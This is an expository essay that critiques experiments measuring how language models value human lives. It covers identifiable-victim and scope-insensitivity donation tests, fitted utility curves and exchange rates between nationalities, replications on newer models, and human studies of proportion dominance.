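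Part of the fall could be due to whether the victim is named. Raiyan's sample text for one victim is about a six-year-old called Amara, while the sample text for 100,000 children names nobody. Comparing only the texts about 10 or more unnamed children would remove this difference.

Number also explains little of the variation in the answers. A logarithmic curve accounts for about 6 per cent of it across all the models, partly because they differ so much from one another. The curve accounts for 33 per cent of the variation in Llama 3 70B's gifts and none in those of Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3-235B.

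As with the Swedish gifts, even a perfectly flat line would not show that a model neglects numbers, because the prompt didn't say that $5 would do more good when more children were in need.

The same objection applies to what Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". When the prompt described each sick child in full, models donated an average of $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight. Kogut and Ritov had told students that the same sum would save either the one child or all eight, which made the group better value. Raiyan wrote in the prompt only that the children might die without adequate funding, so it was unclear how many children a model's $5 would help.

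Without descriptions, the average gifts were $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. Full descriptions added 26 cents for the single child and 46 cents for the group. Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* found the opposite in people, whose gifts rose with identification mainly when there was only one victim. Human results vary with the task, however. When people allocated vaccines in *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, identification increased their willingness to help groups more reliably than their willingness to help individuals.

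Raiyan added details about a single victim step by step. Giving the child's age raised the models' average gift by 38 cents. Adding sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and adding a full life story raised it to $3.62. The "identifiable victim effect" in models may therefore be mostly a response to the victim's youth and to a longer, more moving story, rather than to a name.

### Rokia beside a fund for millions

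Raiyan also tested joint evaluation. When models saw only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 for Rokia and $2.78 for the millions. When they saw both and could split $5 between them or keep some of it, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund, and kept $1.31. These amounts add up to $5.06, which is more than rounding can explain, so some answers may have exceeded the $5 budget.

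Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halved the effect, from a d of 0.14 to 0.07. But the 0.07 comes from comparing gifts to Rokia alone with an average of $2.85 for the joint condition. That average matches neither the $2.47 that Rokia received in that condition nor the $3.75 that models gave away in total, and the comparison doesn't measure a preference between Rokia and the millions. The way models split the budget between Rokia and the fund does measure that preference, and it favored Rokia by $1.19, compared with a gap of 16 cents in separate evaluation. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because a dollar given to Rokia in the joint task was no longer available for the fund, but they don't support the idea that joint evaluation made the models care more about numbers.

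The models' choice was quite different from Kogut and Ritov's forced choice, in which people moved towards the group, so the models did not necessarily do the opposite. The students chose between saving one child and saving seven for the same sum, whereas the models chose between one child, Rokia, and a general fund. A dollar given to the fund need not help more people than a dollar given to Rokia. The prompt also named Rokia first, and models often favour an option because of its position, as earlier sections described.

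### What step-by-step prompts did

Raiyan expected models to favour named victims less if the prompt asked them to reason first. The results depended on what the prompt told them to think about:

| Added instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
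| Utilitarian step-by-step | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The ordinary prompt nearly tripled the effect, and the utilitarian one removed it. Raiyan proposes that a model reasoning step by step builds up emotional justifications for helping the named child, but did not check the models' written reasoning for this.

The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The "ordinary" prompt told models to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The text about Rokia says that the donation will improve her life and that the charity will help to feed, educate and treat her, while the statistical text describes only the need. Rokia's story therefore contains more evidence of impact, which could affect a model's response without any build-up of emotion.

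The utilitarian prompt covered lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare. It closed the gap by raising gifts for the statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts for Rokia, the named child, by 15 cents. The experiment never varied how many people a dollar would save, so this result doesn't show that the models would respond correctly to numbers.

It's also unclear how much the prompts made the models reason. The required answer format put the donation before the explanation, so a model without built-in reasoning that followed it exactly would have named an amount before giving any reasons. The instruction may have worked as a hint about which considerations mattered.

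Teaching models about the identifiable victim effect didn't remove it either. Small and colleagues had found that people who learn about the effect give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. Raiyan says the models closely replicated this pattern, but they gave the named child as much as before and gave statistical victims 18 cents less. The human and model results match only in that total giving fell.

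Role-play might explain the difference. In every experiment after the basic one, the model was told that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". In the lesson, it then read that people usually react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. A model answering as a person would might give less to statistical victims because it had just read that people do. This also limits what the other experiments show, since the gifts may reflect a model's beliefs about human donors rather than the advice it would give to a charity.

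### Choosing the larger group but ignoring its size

A model can pick the larger of two groups almost every time when it sees them together, but give nearly the same answer for each when it sees them separately. Suppose its value function implies a gift of $3.00 to a project that saves 100 people and $3.20 to one that saves 1,000. If it must answer in whole dollars, it gives $3 to each project when it sees them separately. In a forced choice, it only has to compare the two values. If the noise s in the logistic choice rule is 0.04, it picks the project that saves 1,000 people 99 per cent of the time.

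In this example, the model uses the same value function in both tasks and places very little value on the extra 900 lives, so comparisons wouldn't make it spend much more on the larger project. Evaluability offers a different explanation, in which the model places a high value on the extra lives but can't judge whether 1,000 is a large number until it sees 100 beside it. If that explanation is right, an adviser who always showed the model several projects would get much better answers.

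An early informal test fits the second account. A forum user asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model released in 2023, what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem affecting some percentage of its staff. When each percentage was given in a separate conversation, the suggested spending rose less than proportionally and stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25 per cent of staff. This insensitivity to the percentage disappeared when the user asked all the questions in one conversation, starting with the smallest.

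Because the problems were in a single conversation, the model could compare each one with those before it. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another can do the same, so such judgments aren't purely separate. The test was rough, involved one model that is now old, and concerned lost working time instead of lives. The model may also have just continued a rising series of numbers.

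### A test with the same numbers both ways

A better test would show a model the same two numbers separately and together, and change nothing else. One project might save 100 people from a flood and another 1,000, with no names or stories. Researchers would tell the model that each project is certain to save these people and ask for the most a government should pay for it, with no upper limit. This avoids the fixed $5, since paying for the larger project would clearly save more people.

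Hsee's design needs three sets of conversations: one with only the smaller project, one with only the larger, and one with both. Each conversation has to start afresh so that earlier numbers can't affect the model's answer. When both projects appear, the model gives an amount for each, and half of these conversations reverse the order. A separate set would ask which project to fund if only one can be funded, to check whether the model picks the project for the larger group.

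The researcher can then calculate two elasticities. Each is the difference between the average logarithms of the two amounts, divided by ln(10) because one project saves ten times as many people. Suppose the typical amounts are £2 million and £2.4 million in separate evaluation, and £1 million and £6 million in joint evaluation. The elasticities are 0.08 and 0.78, so the model is about ten times as sensitive to number when it can compare. To test whether such a gap could be chance, Hsee used the statistic

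t = (D_J − D_S) / √(S_J²/N_J + S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

where D_J is the average difference between the two answers within a joint conversation, and D_S is the difference between the averages of the two separate sets. S_J² is the variance of the differences in the joint conversations, S_A² and S_B² are the variances of the answers in the separate sets, and each N is the number of independent answers. For this test, the answers would be the logarithms of the amounts. Because repeated runs of one prompt may be nearly identical, the researcher should write at least fifty different scenarios and count each scenario once per condition.

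To find out why the elasticities differ, a fourth set of conversations would show one project and add that similar projects save between 10 and 10,000 people. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | One number alone | One number with the range | Both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model places little value on extra lives | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
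| The number is hard to judge alone | Nearly flat | Steep | Steep |
| The model responds to any visible contrast | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Steep |

The last row covers the possibility that the model infers, just from seeing two numbers side by side, that its answers should differ. To test this directly, the researcher could include pairs of projects that save the same number of people but have different file numbers. If the model offers more for the project with the higher file number, its steep response to lives in joint evaluation is weak evidence that it gives weight to how many people each project saves.

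## Fitting a value curve to choices and computing exchange rates between lives

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure is an *exchange rate*, the number of lives of one kind that have the same value as one life of another kind under a fitted value function. The researchers inferred the rate from GPT-4o's choices, and the model never stated it. They gave the model many choices between two outcomes, fitted a value to each outcome, fitted a curve to those values for each country, and calculated the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reached the same height. Each step affects what the rate means.

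### From choices to utilities

Each question described two outcomes, such as a number of people from some country being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers called these outcomes "observations about the state of the world" and asked which state the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented the options in both orders.

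Averaging over both orders of the options removes a model's bias toward one letter, but it can also make real preferences look weaker. Suppose a model prefers outcome X by one logit and is biased toward answering "A" by three logits. It picks X 98 per cent of the time when X is option A and 12 per cent when X is option B, an average of 55 per cent. Without the bias, it would pick X 73 per cent of the time.

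When two options were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this reflects indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting choices left out of the fit. This is good evidence that most of these cases were near-ties, though some could still be weak preferences.

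To turn the percentages into numbers, which they call *utilities*, the researchers used a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. This is the bell-curve rule mentioned earlier, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

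The function Φ converts the gap between the means, measured in units of noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 0.69 gives about 75 per cent, and 2 gives 98 per cent. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices.

As with the logistic rule, the choices don't determine a zero point or an absolute scale for these utilities. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) follows the usual convention for Thurstone's original model and sets the noise to 1.

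The main set of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. Rather than asking about all of them, a program selected pairs, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons. The fitted utilities also imply an order for pairs the model was never asked about, and that order is sometimes wrong. A forum user who reran the code found cases where receiving $600,000 had a higher utility than receiving $800,000, although the models seemed to get such pairs right when asked directly.

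*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later study that used the same method, checked for such errors by testing whether the fitted utilities rose with the number of people saved within each country and each religion. It counted every unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which makes a refusal look the same as indifference.

### Where two curves meet

For each kind of life, Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the logarithmic value function

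U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. The slope a measures how strongly the model's choices respond to number, and b is the utility of a single life, because ln(1) is 0.

Suppose the curves for two countries, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.3, but b is 0.69 for X and 0 for Y:

| Lives saved | Utility, country X | Utility, country Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
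| 100 | 2.07 | 1.38 |

Saving one person from X has the same utility as saving ten from Y, and saving ten from X has the same utility as saving 100 from Y, so the exchange rate is ten Y lives for one X life.

To find the rate in general, set the utility of N lives from X equal to the utility of M lives from Y and solve for M:

M = N^(a_X/a_Y) · e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y)

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to M/N = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a). In the example, that is e^(0.69/0.3), or 10.

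If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. For example, if X has a slope of 0.5 and a b of 0, and Y has a slope of 0.4 and a b of 0.2, one X life is worth about 0.6 of a Y life, but 1,000 X lives are worth about 3,400 Y lives. On these curves, Y lives are worth more in small groups and X lives are worth more in large ones. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one rate for each pair of countries, which would hide a reversal like this.

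### How a mild preference becomes a large rate

The formula divides the gap in b by the slope and then takes the exponential, so the exchange rate becomes very large when a model's choices barely depend on the number of lives. In the next table, only the slope differs from row to row. In every row, the model saves the people from X about 75 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal.

| Slope a | How often the model picks ten people over one from the same country | Y lives equal to one X life |
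|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 1,000 |

A rate of ten means that nationality affects the model's choices as much as a tenfold difference in numbers does. This can happen because nationality matters a great deal or because numbers matter very little, so a model with severe scope insensitivity will have extreme exchange rates even if its preferences between countries are mild.

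A shallow slope also magnifies errors. If the estimate of b for country X is 0.1 too high, the exchange rate is 11 per cent too high at a slope of 1, but 2.7 times the correct value at a slope of 0.1.

Mazeika and colleagues left out any group whose curve fitted badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. This check wouldn't catch a model that ignored numbers altogether. Its utilities for one country would all be about the same, so a flat line would fit them almost perfectly and pass, but the resulting exchange rates would be close to meaningless. Readers need to see a and b beside each rate, with margins of error, to tell a strong preference between groups from a weak response to number.

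### What a logarithmic curve can show

On a logarithmic curve, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds the same utility as saving two instead of one, because only the ratio matters. With a slope of 0.3 and the noise used above, the model picks the larger group 58 per cent of the time in both cases.

The model might value every life the same but judge large groups less precisely, so that it tells 2,000 from 1,000 no more reliably than it tells 2 from 1. The curve would then measure how well the model distinguishes quantities, not how much it values each further life, so it wouldn't show that the model values 1,000 extra lives no more than one.

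The two explanations predict the same choices between outcomes that are certain, so no number of such choices can decide between them. Suppose a model picks the option with the higher value of a·ln(N) + noise. Dividing both values by a and taking exponentials never changes which is larger, so the model is also picking the option with the higher value of N × e^(noise/a). In this second formula, value is proportional to the number of lives, as on the linear benchmark, and the noise multiplies the value instead of adding to it.

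The disagreement already exists in practice. *UtilityBench* (2026), which estimates how serious different errors by language models would be, treats its fitted scores as logarithms. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing A over B is A's worth divided by the combined worth of A and B, and each score is the logarithm of an option's worth. If worth is proportional to the number of lives, the probability of choosing two lives over one is two-thirds, the same as for 2,000 over 1,000. The scores then rise with the logarithm of the number of lives, with a slope of 1, even though each additional life adds the same worth.

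*UtilityBench* therefore takes the exponential of each score before using it as a cost. The comparisons don't supply a unit, so it sets one by giving the median item a cost of 2. The same conversion would turn a Bradley–Terry score of a·ln(N) + b into a worth proportional to N^a. A slope a of 1 would match the linear benchmark, and a slope of 0.3 would give a power curve with an exponent of 0.3.

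Imprecise reading of the numbers is an unconvincing explanation for shallow slopes. At a slope of 0.3, the multiplying noise would typically make a group seem about ten times larger or smaller than it is, but a modern model can easily identify 2,000 as more than 1,000. The noise would have to enter somewhere else, perhaps in how the model values saving a group. Diminishing sensitivity seems more likely than misreading, but that is a judgment about how models work, and the choices can't confirm it.

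Choices involving risk can provide the missing information. Suppose a model can save ten people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving 30. The gamble is better under the linear benchmark, because it saves 15 people on average, but the certain option is better under a power curve with an exponent of 0.3. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, though mainly to see whether models combine utilities and probabilities consistently.

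The exchange rate is the same under both explanations, because the model is indifferent between the same options in each. Taking the exponential of two curves doesn't move the point where they meet, so if one X life equals ten Y lives on the logarithmic curves, it still does after the conversion.

A good logarithmic fit rules out the simple account that a model values every life equally and its choices are equally noisy at every number of lives. Such a model would choose 2,000 lives over 1,000 far more consistently than 2 over 1. The fit is weaker evidence that the curve is exactly logarithmic. For example, if utilities followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.3 and rose by two units between 1 and 1,000 lives, a logarithmic curve fitted to them at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives would have a mean squared error of 0.047, just inside the cut-off. However, GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts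 of wellbeing followed a logarithmic curve very closely, so the real fits may be much better than the cut-off requires.

### The dispute over GPT-4o and nationality

In GPT-4o's exchange rates, American lives were worth much less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. In a separate experiment on religion, the model appeared to trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues call these "morally concerning biases" and note that the model may deny them if asked directly.

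One critic objected that the phrase "willing to trade off" implies much more than the experiment tested. A reader might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing nine Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, to weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or, if it ran a company, to accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American staff as among Japanese staff. Researchers could simulate each of these situations and change only the nationalities, but the experiment collected one-letter answers about states of the world.

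Mazeika replied that the logarithmic curves fitted very well and that other phrasings had given similar results. His reply answers doubts about the calculation, but not about what GPT-4o would do. He also argued that values matter even when nobody acts on them, since most people would worry about someone who claimed to hate the people of another country. They would, but that person has stated the hatred outright, whereas the researchers inferred GPT-4o's rates from a curve.

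Another objection is that GPT-4o may have been comparing two pieces of news, because the prompt didn't state that choosing one group meant the other would die. Hearing that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad news, because malaria is rare in the United States and a case could mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian's recovery without valuing American lives any less.

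Mazeika answered that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so learning of such patients in one country shouldn't suggest anything else about it. Adding the words "who would otherwise die" had also made little difference to the size of the utilities. The forum user who raised the objection went further and rewrote each option to state who would be saved and who would die. These are the results for GPT-4o:

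| Exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Every rate moved closer to one, but the order of these groups stayed the same. The original wording gave 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life, rather than the roughly ten in the published result, so the estimate isn't very precise even when the experiment is unchanged.

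The rates may be smaller because spelling out the deaths made GPT-4o respond more strongly to numbers, not because its preferences between groups weakened. A stronger response to numbers means a steeper slope, and if all the curves share one slope, making it k times as steep divides the logarithm of every rate by k. The country results fit this explanation, since the logarithm shrank by nearly the same factor for the United States (3.4) and Nigeria (3.3). In that case, GPT-4o might have favoured Japanese over American patients as often as before when the numbers were equal.

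Two matching factors could be a coincidence. In the religion results, the logarithm shrank by a factor of 5.3 for Christians but only 1.8 for Muslims, so a steeper slope can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the fitted values of a and b under both wordings would show how much each contributed.

Mazeika conceded that the prompt should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. Mazeika also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and compared this to the difference between people's fast and slow judgments, but gave no figures. If Mazeika is right, the published rates are a poor guide to what a reasoning model would choose, although reasoning, too, might change the rates by making models respond more steeply to numbers.

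*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the forced choice had created the preferences. It asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the 11 countries from the original analysis. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the middle option, "No preference", for every pair. When that option was removed, leaving a four-point scale, it rated some countries above others.

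This shows that GPT-4o's preferences disappear when it can answer "no preference", but it doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. An indifferent model should split evenly between two countries once the researcher averages over both orders, and GPT-4o didn't. A biased person might also answer "no preference" because it is socially acceptable. Offering the neutral answer when the numbers differ would be more informative. If GPT-4o values all lives equally, it should prefer saving five Americans to saving one Japanese person, whereas an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would mean it should prefer saving the Japanese person.

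### Replications on newer models

The blogger Arctotherium (2025) ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models because the original study's models were well behind the frontier. The results published in October 2025 covered race, sex, religion and immigration status, and a November follow-up covered political affiliation.

In the October results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that a white life was worth about an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5's choices implied nearly equal values for all racial groups except white people, whose lives counted for about a twentieth as much as others. Every model except Grok 4 Fast favoured women over men to some degree. Grok 4 Fast's choices were roughly even-handed on both race and sex. Arctotherium believes that xAI, Grok's developer, made it so deliberately, but has no direct evidence.

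These rates have the same ambiguity as GPT-4o's. With the noise used in the earlier examples, a rate of twenty means that the model picks the favoured group, when the numbers are equal, 82 per cent of the time if the slope is 0.3 but only 62 per cent if it is 0.1. Either bias would be worth correcting, but most people would imagine something different on reading that one life is worth twenty others.

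In the immigration results, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any category and "illegal aliens" nearly the lowest, although the two phrases describe the same people. No consistent valuation of those people could produce both results. A reader of the results suggested that the models respond to the tone in which their training text uses each phrase. If so, describing white people differently, perhaps as Americans of German ancestry, should change their exchange rate considerably, but nobody appears to have tried this.

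At the most extreme rate, Haiku valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 agents of the US immigration enforcement agency. Rates that large are very sensitive to the fit, so the direction of the preference is much better established than its size. For example, if both groups' curves have the same slope and the estimate of that slope is 10 per cent too low, the correct figure is about 2,900.

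In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether exchange rates depend on the task a model is performing. They used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let them reason briefly before choosing. Some prompts asked only for the choice, and others had the model make it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

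The factor of 2.47 describes a change in a ratio of utilities, not in the number of lives treated as equal to one life. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and define the exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's. If saving a life has a utility of 1.2 in one region and 1.0 in another, their rate is 1.2, while the method based on fitted curves, with a slope of 0.3, would give e^(0.2/0.3), or 1.9 lives. Their median covers money, animals and AI systems as well as human lives. Comparing the highest of five noisy estimates with the lowest also exaggerates the change. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

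In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applied a related method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with their reasoning modes turned off. The models chose between pairs of public figures, companies or countries. One question, for example, asked which of two countries they trusted more to be a force for good. The resulting scores can rank countries, but none of the questions involved a number of lives, so there is no slope a for converting a gap between two countries' scores into a number of people.

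## The number saved and the share saved

The questions behind the value curves in the last section gave the number of people saved but not the number in danger. People who judge rescue programmes often respond to both. The *reference group* is the set of people at risk with which someone compares the number saved. *Proportion dominance* means giving more weight to the share of that group saved than to the number saved. No published experiment appears to have measured it in a language model, whether in triage, vaccine or aid-allocation tasks, so the evidence so far is about people.

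### A model with two exponents

A simple model gives the share its own weight:

V = n^α × (n/N)^β

Here n is the number saved and N is the number at risk. The exponent α measures sensitivity to the number saved, and β measures the weight on the share saved. In the linear benchmark, α is 1 and β is 0, so N makes no difference.

The table compares a programme that saves 90 people out of 100 with one that saves 200 out of 10,000, with α set to 1.

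| β | Saving 90 of 100 | Saving 200 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 135 |
| 0.21 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 28 |

Once β passes 0.21, the model ranks saving 90 people above saving 200, even though 110 more people die. Diminishing sensitivity to lives saved can't produce this result. It makes α smaller than 1, but n^α still rises with n, so saving 200 people always ranks above saving 90 when β is 0.

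Diminishing sensitivity to *deaths* is harder to tell apart from proportion dominance. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggested that cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 seems a bigger gain than cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) still describes the effect this way, saying that a life loses value when it is one of many in danger. On this account, N matters only because it sets the starting point on a curve of deaths. The last lives saved in a disaster are then worth more than the first, whereas the share model values them equally.

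### Aid to refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran their experiments around the time of the 1994 Rwandan refugee crisis. In one, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small country. Two aid programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students first weighed each aid programme against a transport programme and a jobs programme at home, rather than against the other aid programme. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive scores favour the refugees, the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. At the end, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14 per cent said the larger, and the rest had no preference.

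In another experiment, researchers asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp. The plane would meet 45 per cent of the need in a small camp and 2 per cent in a large one. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93 per cent of the time for small camps and 59 per cent for large ones. These figures exclude the 17 per cent of students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

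The plane arrived either early in the relief effort, when other aid met only 5 per cent of the need, or late, when it would bring the total to 95 per cent. Late aid scored 5.73 and early aid 5.27, as a curve of deaths predicts. But if unmet need is used to represent deaths, power curves with exponents from 0.32 to 0.88 all predict a timing effect about three-quarters as large as the effect of camp size, and the actual timing effect was only a quarter as large. The comparison is rough because ratings needn't be proportional to value, but it suggests that the students responded mainly to the share saved.

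The effect is well known but has replicated inconsistently. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 British and American participants. The plane experiment replicated twice, but the experiment with programmes at home gave the reverse result all three times, with participants favouring the larger camp.

Ziano and colleagues list several possible causes, including the way participants compared the programmes and the priority they gave to their own country. The information in the prompts may also matter, because the plane scenarios stated what percentage of the need the aid would meet, while the other experiment gave only the size of each camp. Without a percentage, a camp of 250,000 may look like the worse emergency.

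### How the weight on share changes with the question

In a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity. The students stated the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. They answered for three diseases, knowing only that these had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the previous year. For 107 students, the minimum rose with the number of deaths, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 47 gave the same number every time, with a median of 100.

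These answers allow a rough estimate of β. If the three minimums are equally worthy of the money, n in the model rises in proportion to N^(β/(α+β)). The medians rose about 11-fold while N rose 19-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.81, so β was more than four times α for the students whose answers rose.

The same students then ranked three treatments, this time knowing how many lives each would save:

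| Treatment | Lives saved | Deaths last year | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | 15,000 | 67% |
| Y | 15,000 | 160,000 | 9% |
| Z | 20,000 | 290,000 | 7% |

Of the 164 students who answered, 99 ranked the treatments strictly by the number of lives saved, which requires β to be less than about a fifth of α. At least 41 students must have both ranked the treatments this way and raised their minimums as the size of the disease increased. The weight they gave to the share saved therefore depended on the question, probably in part because a number of lives is hard to judge on its own. Even so, 50 students ranked X above Z, giving up 10,000 lives for a higher share.

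*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) also found the effect when people saw both options. In one scenario, an antibiotic could save 225 of 300 people in one city or 230 of 920 in another. Across ten such scenarios, some about natural resources instead of people, 44 students favoured the larger share in 48 per cent of their side-by-side answers. In the antibiotic scenario, choosing the larger share meant saving only five fewer people, so a β of one-fiftieth of α is enough to favour it. The result shows that many people give share some weight, but not that they would sacrifice many lives for it.

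In Bartels's follow-up with 70 students, 49 said afterwards that the difference in the number saved should matter more than the difference in the share saved. Those who had leaned towards the share tended to say they should have given more weight to the number or less to the share.

Bartels found the same habit in judgments about discounts. Bartels asked students what discount on a $20 calculator would be as attractive as $10 off a $100 jacket, or the reverse. About a third of the answers matched the percentages instead of the dollar amounts, so that $2 off the calculator counted as much as $10 off the jacket.

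This fits Baron's suggestion, in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (1997), that people confuse proportions with differences. Baron's subjects would pay less for government medical insurance against a disease when there were more people who could not be cured, even though the number who could be cured stayed the same. In another experiment, subjects would pay the same amount for a risk reduction whether it was stated as a percentage or in lives, even though they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. If Baron is right, β partly measures an error in reasoning rather than a value.

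*Proportion dominance in valuing lives* supports this for cases where saving a larger share means saving fewer people. People who preferred saving 10 of 10 to saving 11 of 100 did worse on tests of reflection and numeracy. Preferring the larger share was not linked to worse scores when both options saved the same number of people. Using share to break a tie may therefore be a considered view, even if choosing to save fewer people for the sake of a larger share usually isn't.

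### Children who cannot be helped

A reference group may include people whom no one can help. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) asked 543 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would feel if they gave money to help a named child. The average was 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 when the child appeared beside one whom the donor could not help, and 47.1 beside six such children. Fitting the share model to the first and last figures gives a β of about 0.08.

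The drop may have little to do with proportions. When the researchers replaced the six children with neutral shapes, the warm glow did not fall. When they used upsetting photographs unrelated to the child, such as one of a shark, it fell about as far as it did with the six children. The researchers conclude that bad feelings from any source dampen the good feeling of helping. Fitting β would attribute this drop to a weight on share, although the unrelated photographs don't change what share of the children a donor can help.

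These experiments mainly measured people's feelings rather than their donations. In the one experiment that asked about money, 94 Swedish students offered an average of 26.5 kronor to a single child and 20.2 kronor when the gift would help one of two children. The students didn't know which of the two would be helped, so uncertainty may explain some of the difference.

### Whether a high share signals a good programme

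Someone who values every life equally might still prefer a programme that saves a high share of the people at risk, taking the high share as a sign that the programme works. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, described one road-safety programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at one interchange, and another that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of 41 people who compared the two directly, 21 chose the interchange, 3 chose the national programme and 17 called them equally important. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that the interchange programme may have seemed more effective, more believable or better value. It's easy to imagine engineers making one interchange safe, but a fall from 50,000 deaths to 49,975 would be hard to verify.

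This defence is reasonable when the number saved is in doubt, but it explains less when people accept that number. Most students in the refugee-camp experiments understood that the aid would save the same number of people in either camp. They might still have feared riots over scarce water or reinfection in a crowded camp. Both dangers should be greatest in a large camp before most of the need is met, but the students rated aid to large camps lower by about the same amount when most of the need had already been met.

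In another experiment, Jenni and Loewenstein kept the programme the same but changed the group to which the deaths were compared. They asked 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport what priority to give to barriers and a footbridge at a junction where two pedestrians died each year. They described these deaths as 2 of 4 at the junction, 2 of 112 in the region, or 2 of 1,700 in the state. As the comparison group grew, the average priority, measured relative to each person's other ratings, fell from 0.66 to 0.19 to −0.25.

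Mentioning the rest of Pennsylvania doesn't make the footbridge any less effective, so the defence can't easily explain this pattern. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs a larger replication.

The footbridge example also shows what is wrong with using β to guide policy. With a β of 0.5, the same project is worth 21 times as much when the reference group is the junction as when it is the state, and nothing about the deaths determines which group is right. Jenni and Loewenstein allow for exceptions, such as a disease that wipes out a whole family or a small community. That seems right, because the survivors of a half-destroyed village still have some of their community, which scattered survivors don't. But this is a reason to value communities, not every group a writer happens to name.

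### Measuring β in a language model

Existing experiments on models can't separate the effect of the number saved from the effect of the share saved. In a choice between five people and one, saving the five also saves the larger share of everyone in danger, so number and share favour the same option. Raiyan's donation prompts contrasted one child with millions, but the appeals also differed in names, stories and what the money would do.

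An experiment could separate the two exponents by asking for the most a government should pay for a programme, with no upper limit. If payments are proportional to V, their elasticities give the exponents:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Example | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number at risk | Number saved | 200 of 250, then 200 of 250,000 | −β |
| Number saved and number at risk | Share saved | 200 of 250, then 2,000 of 2,500 | α |
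| Number saved | Number at risk | 200 of 250,000, then 2,000 of 250,000 | α + β |

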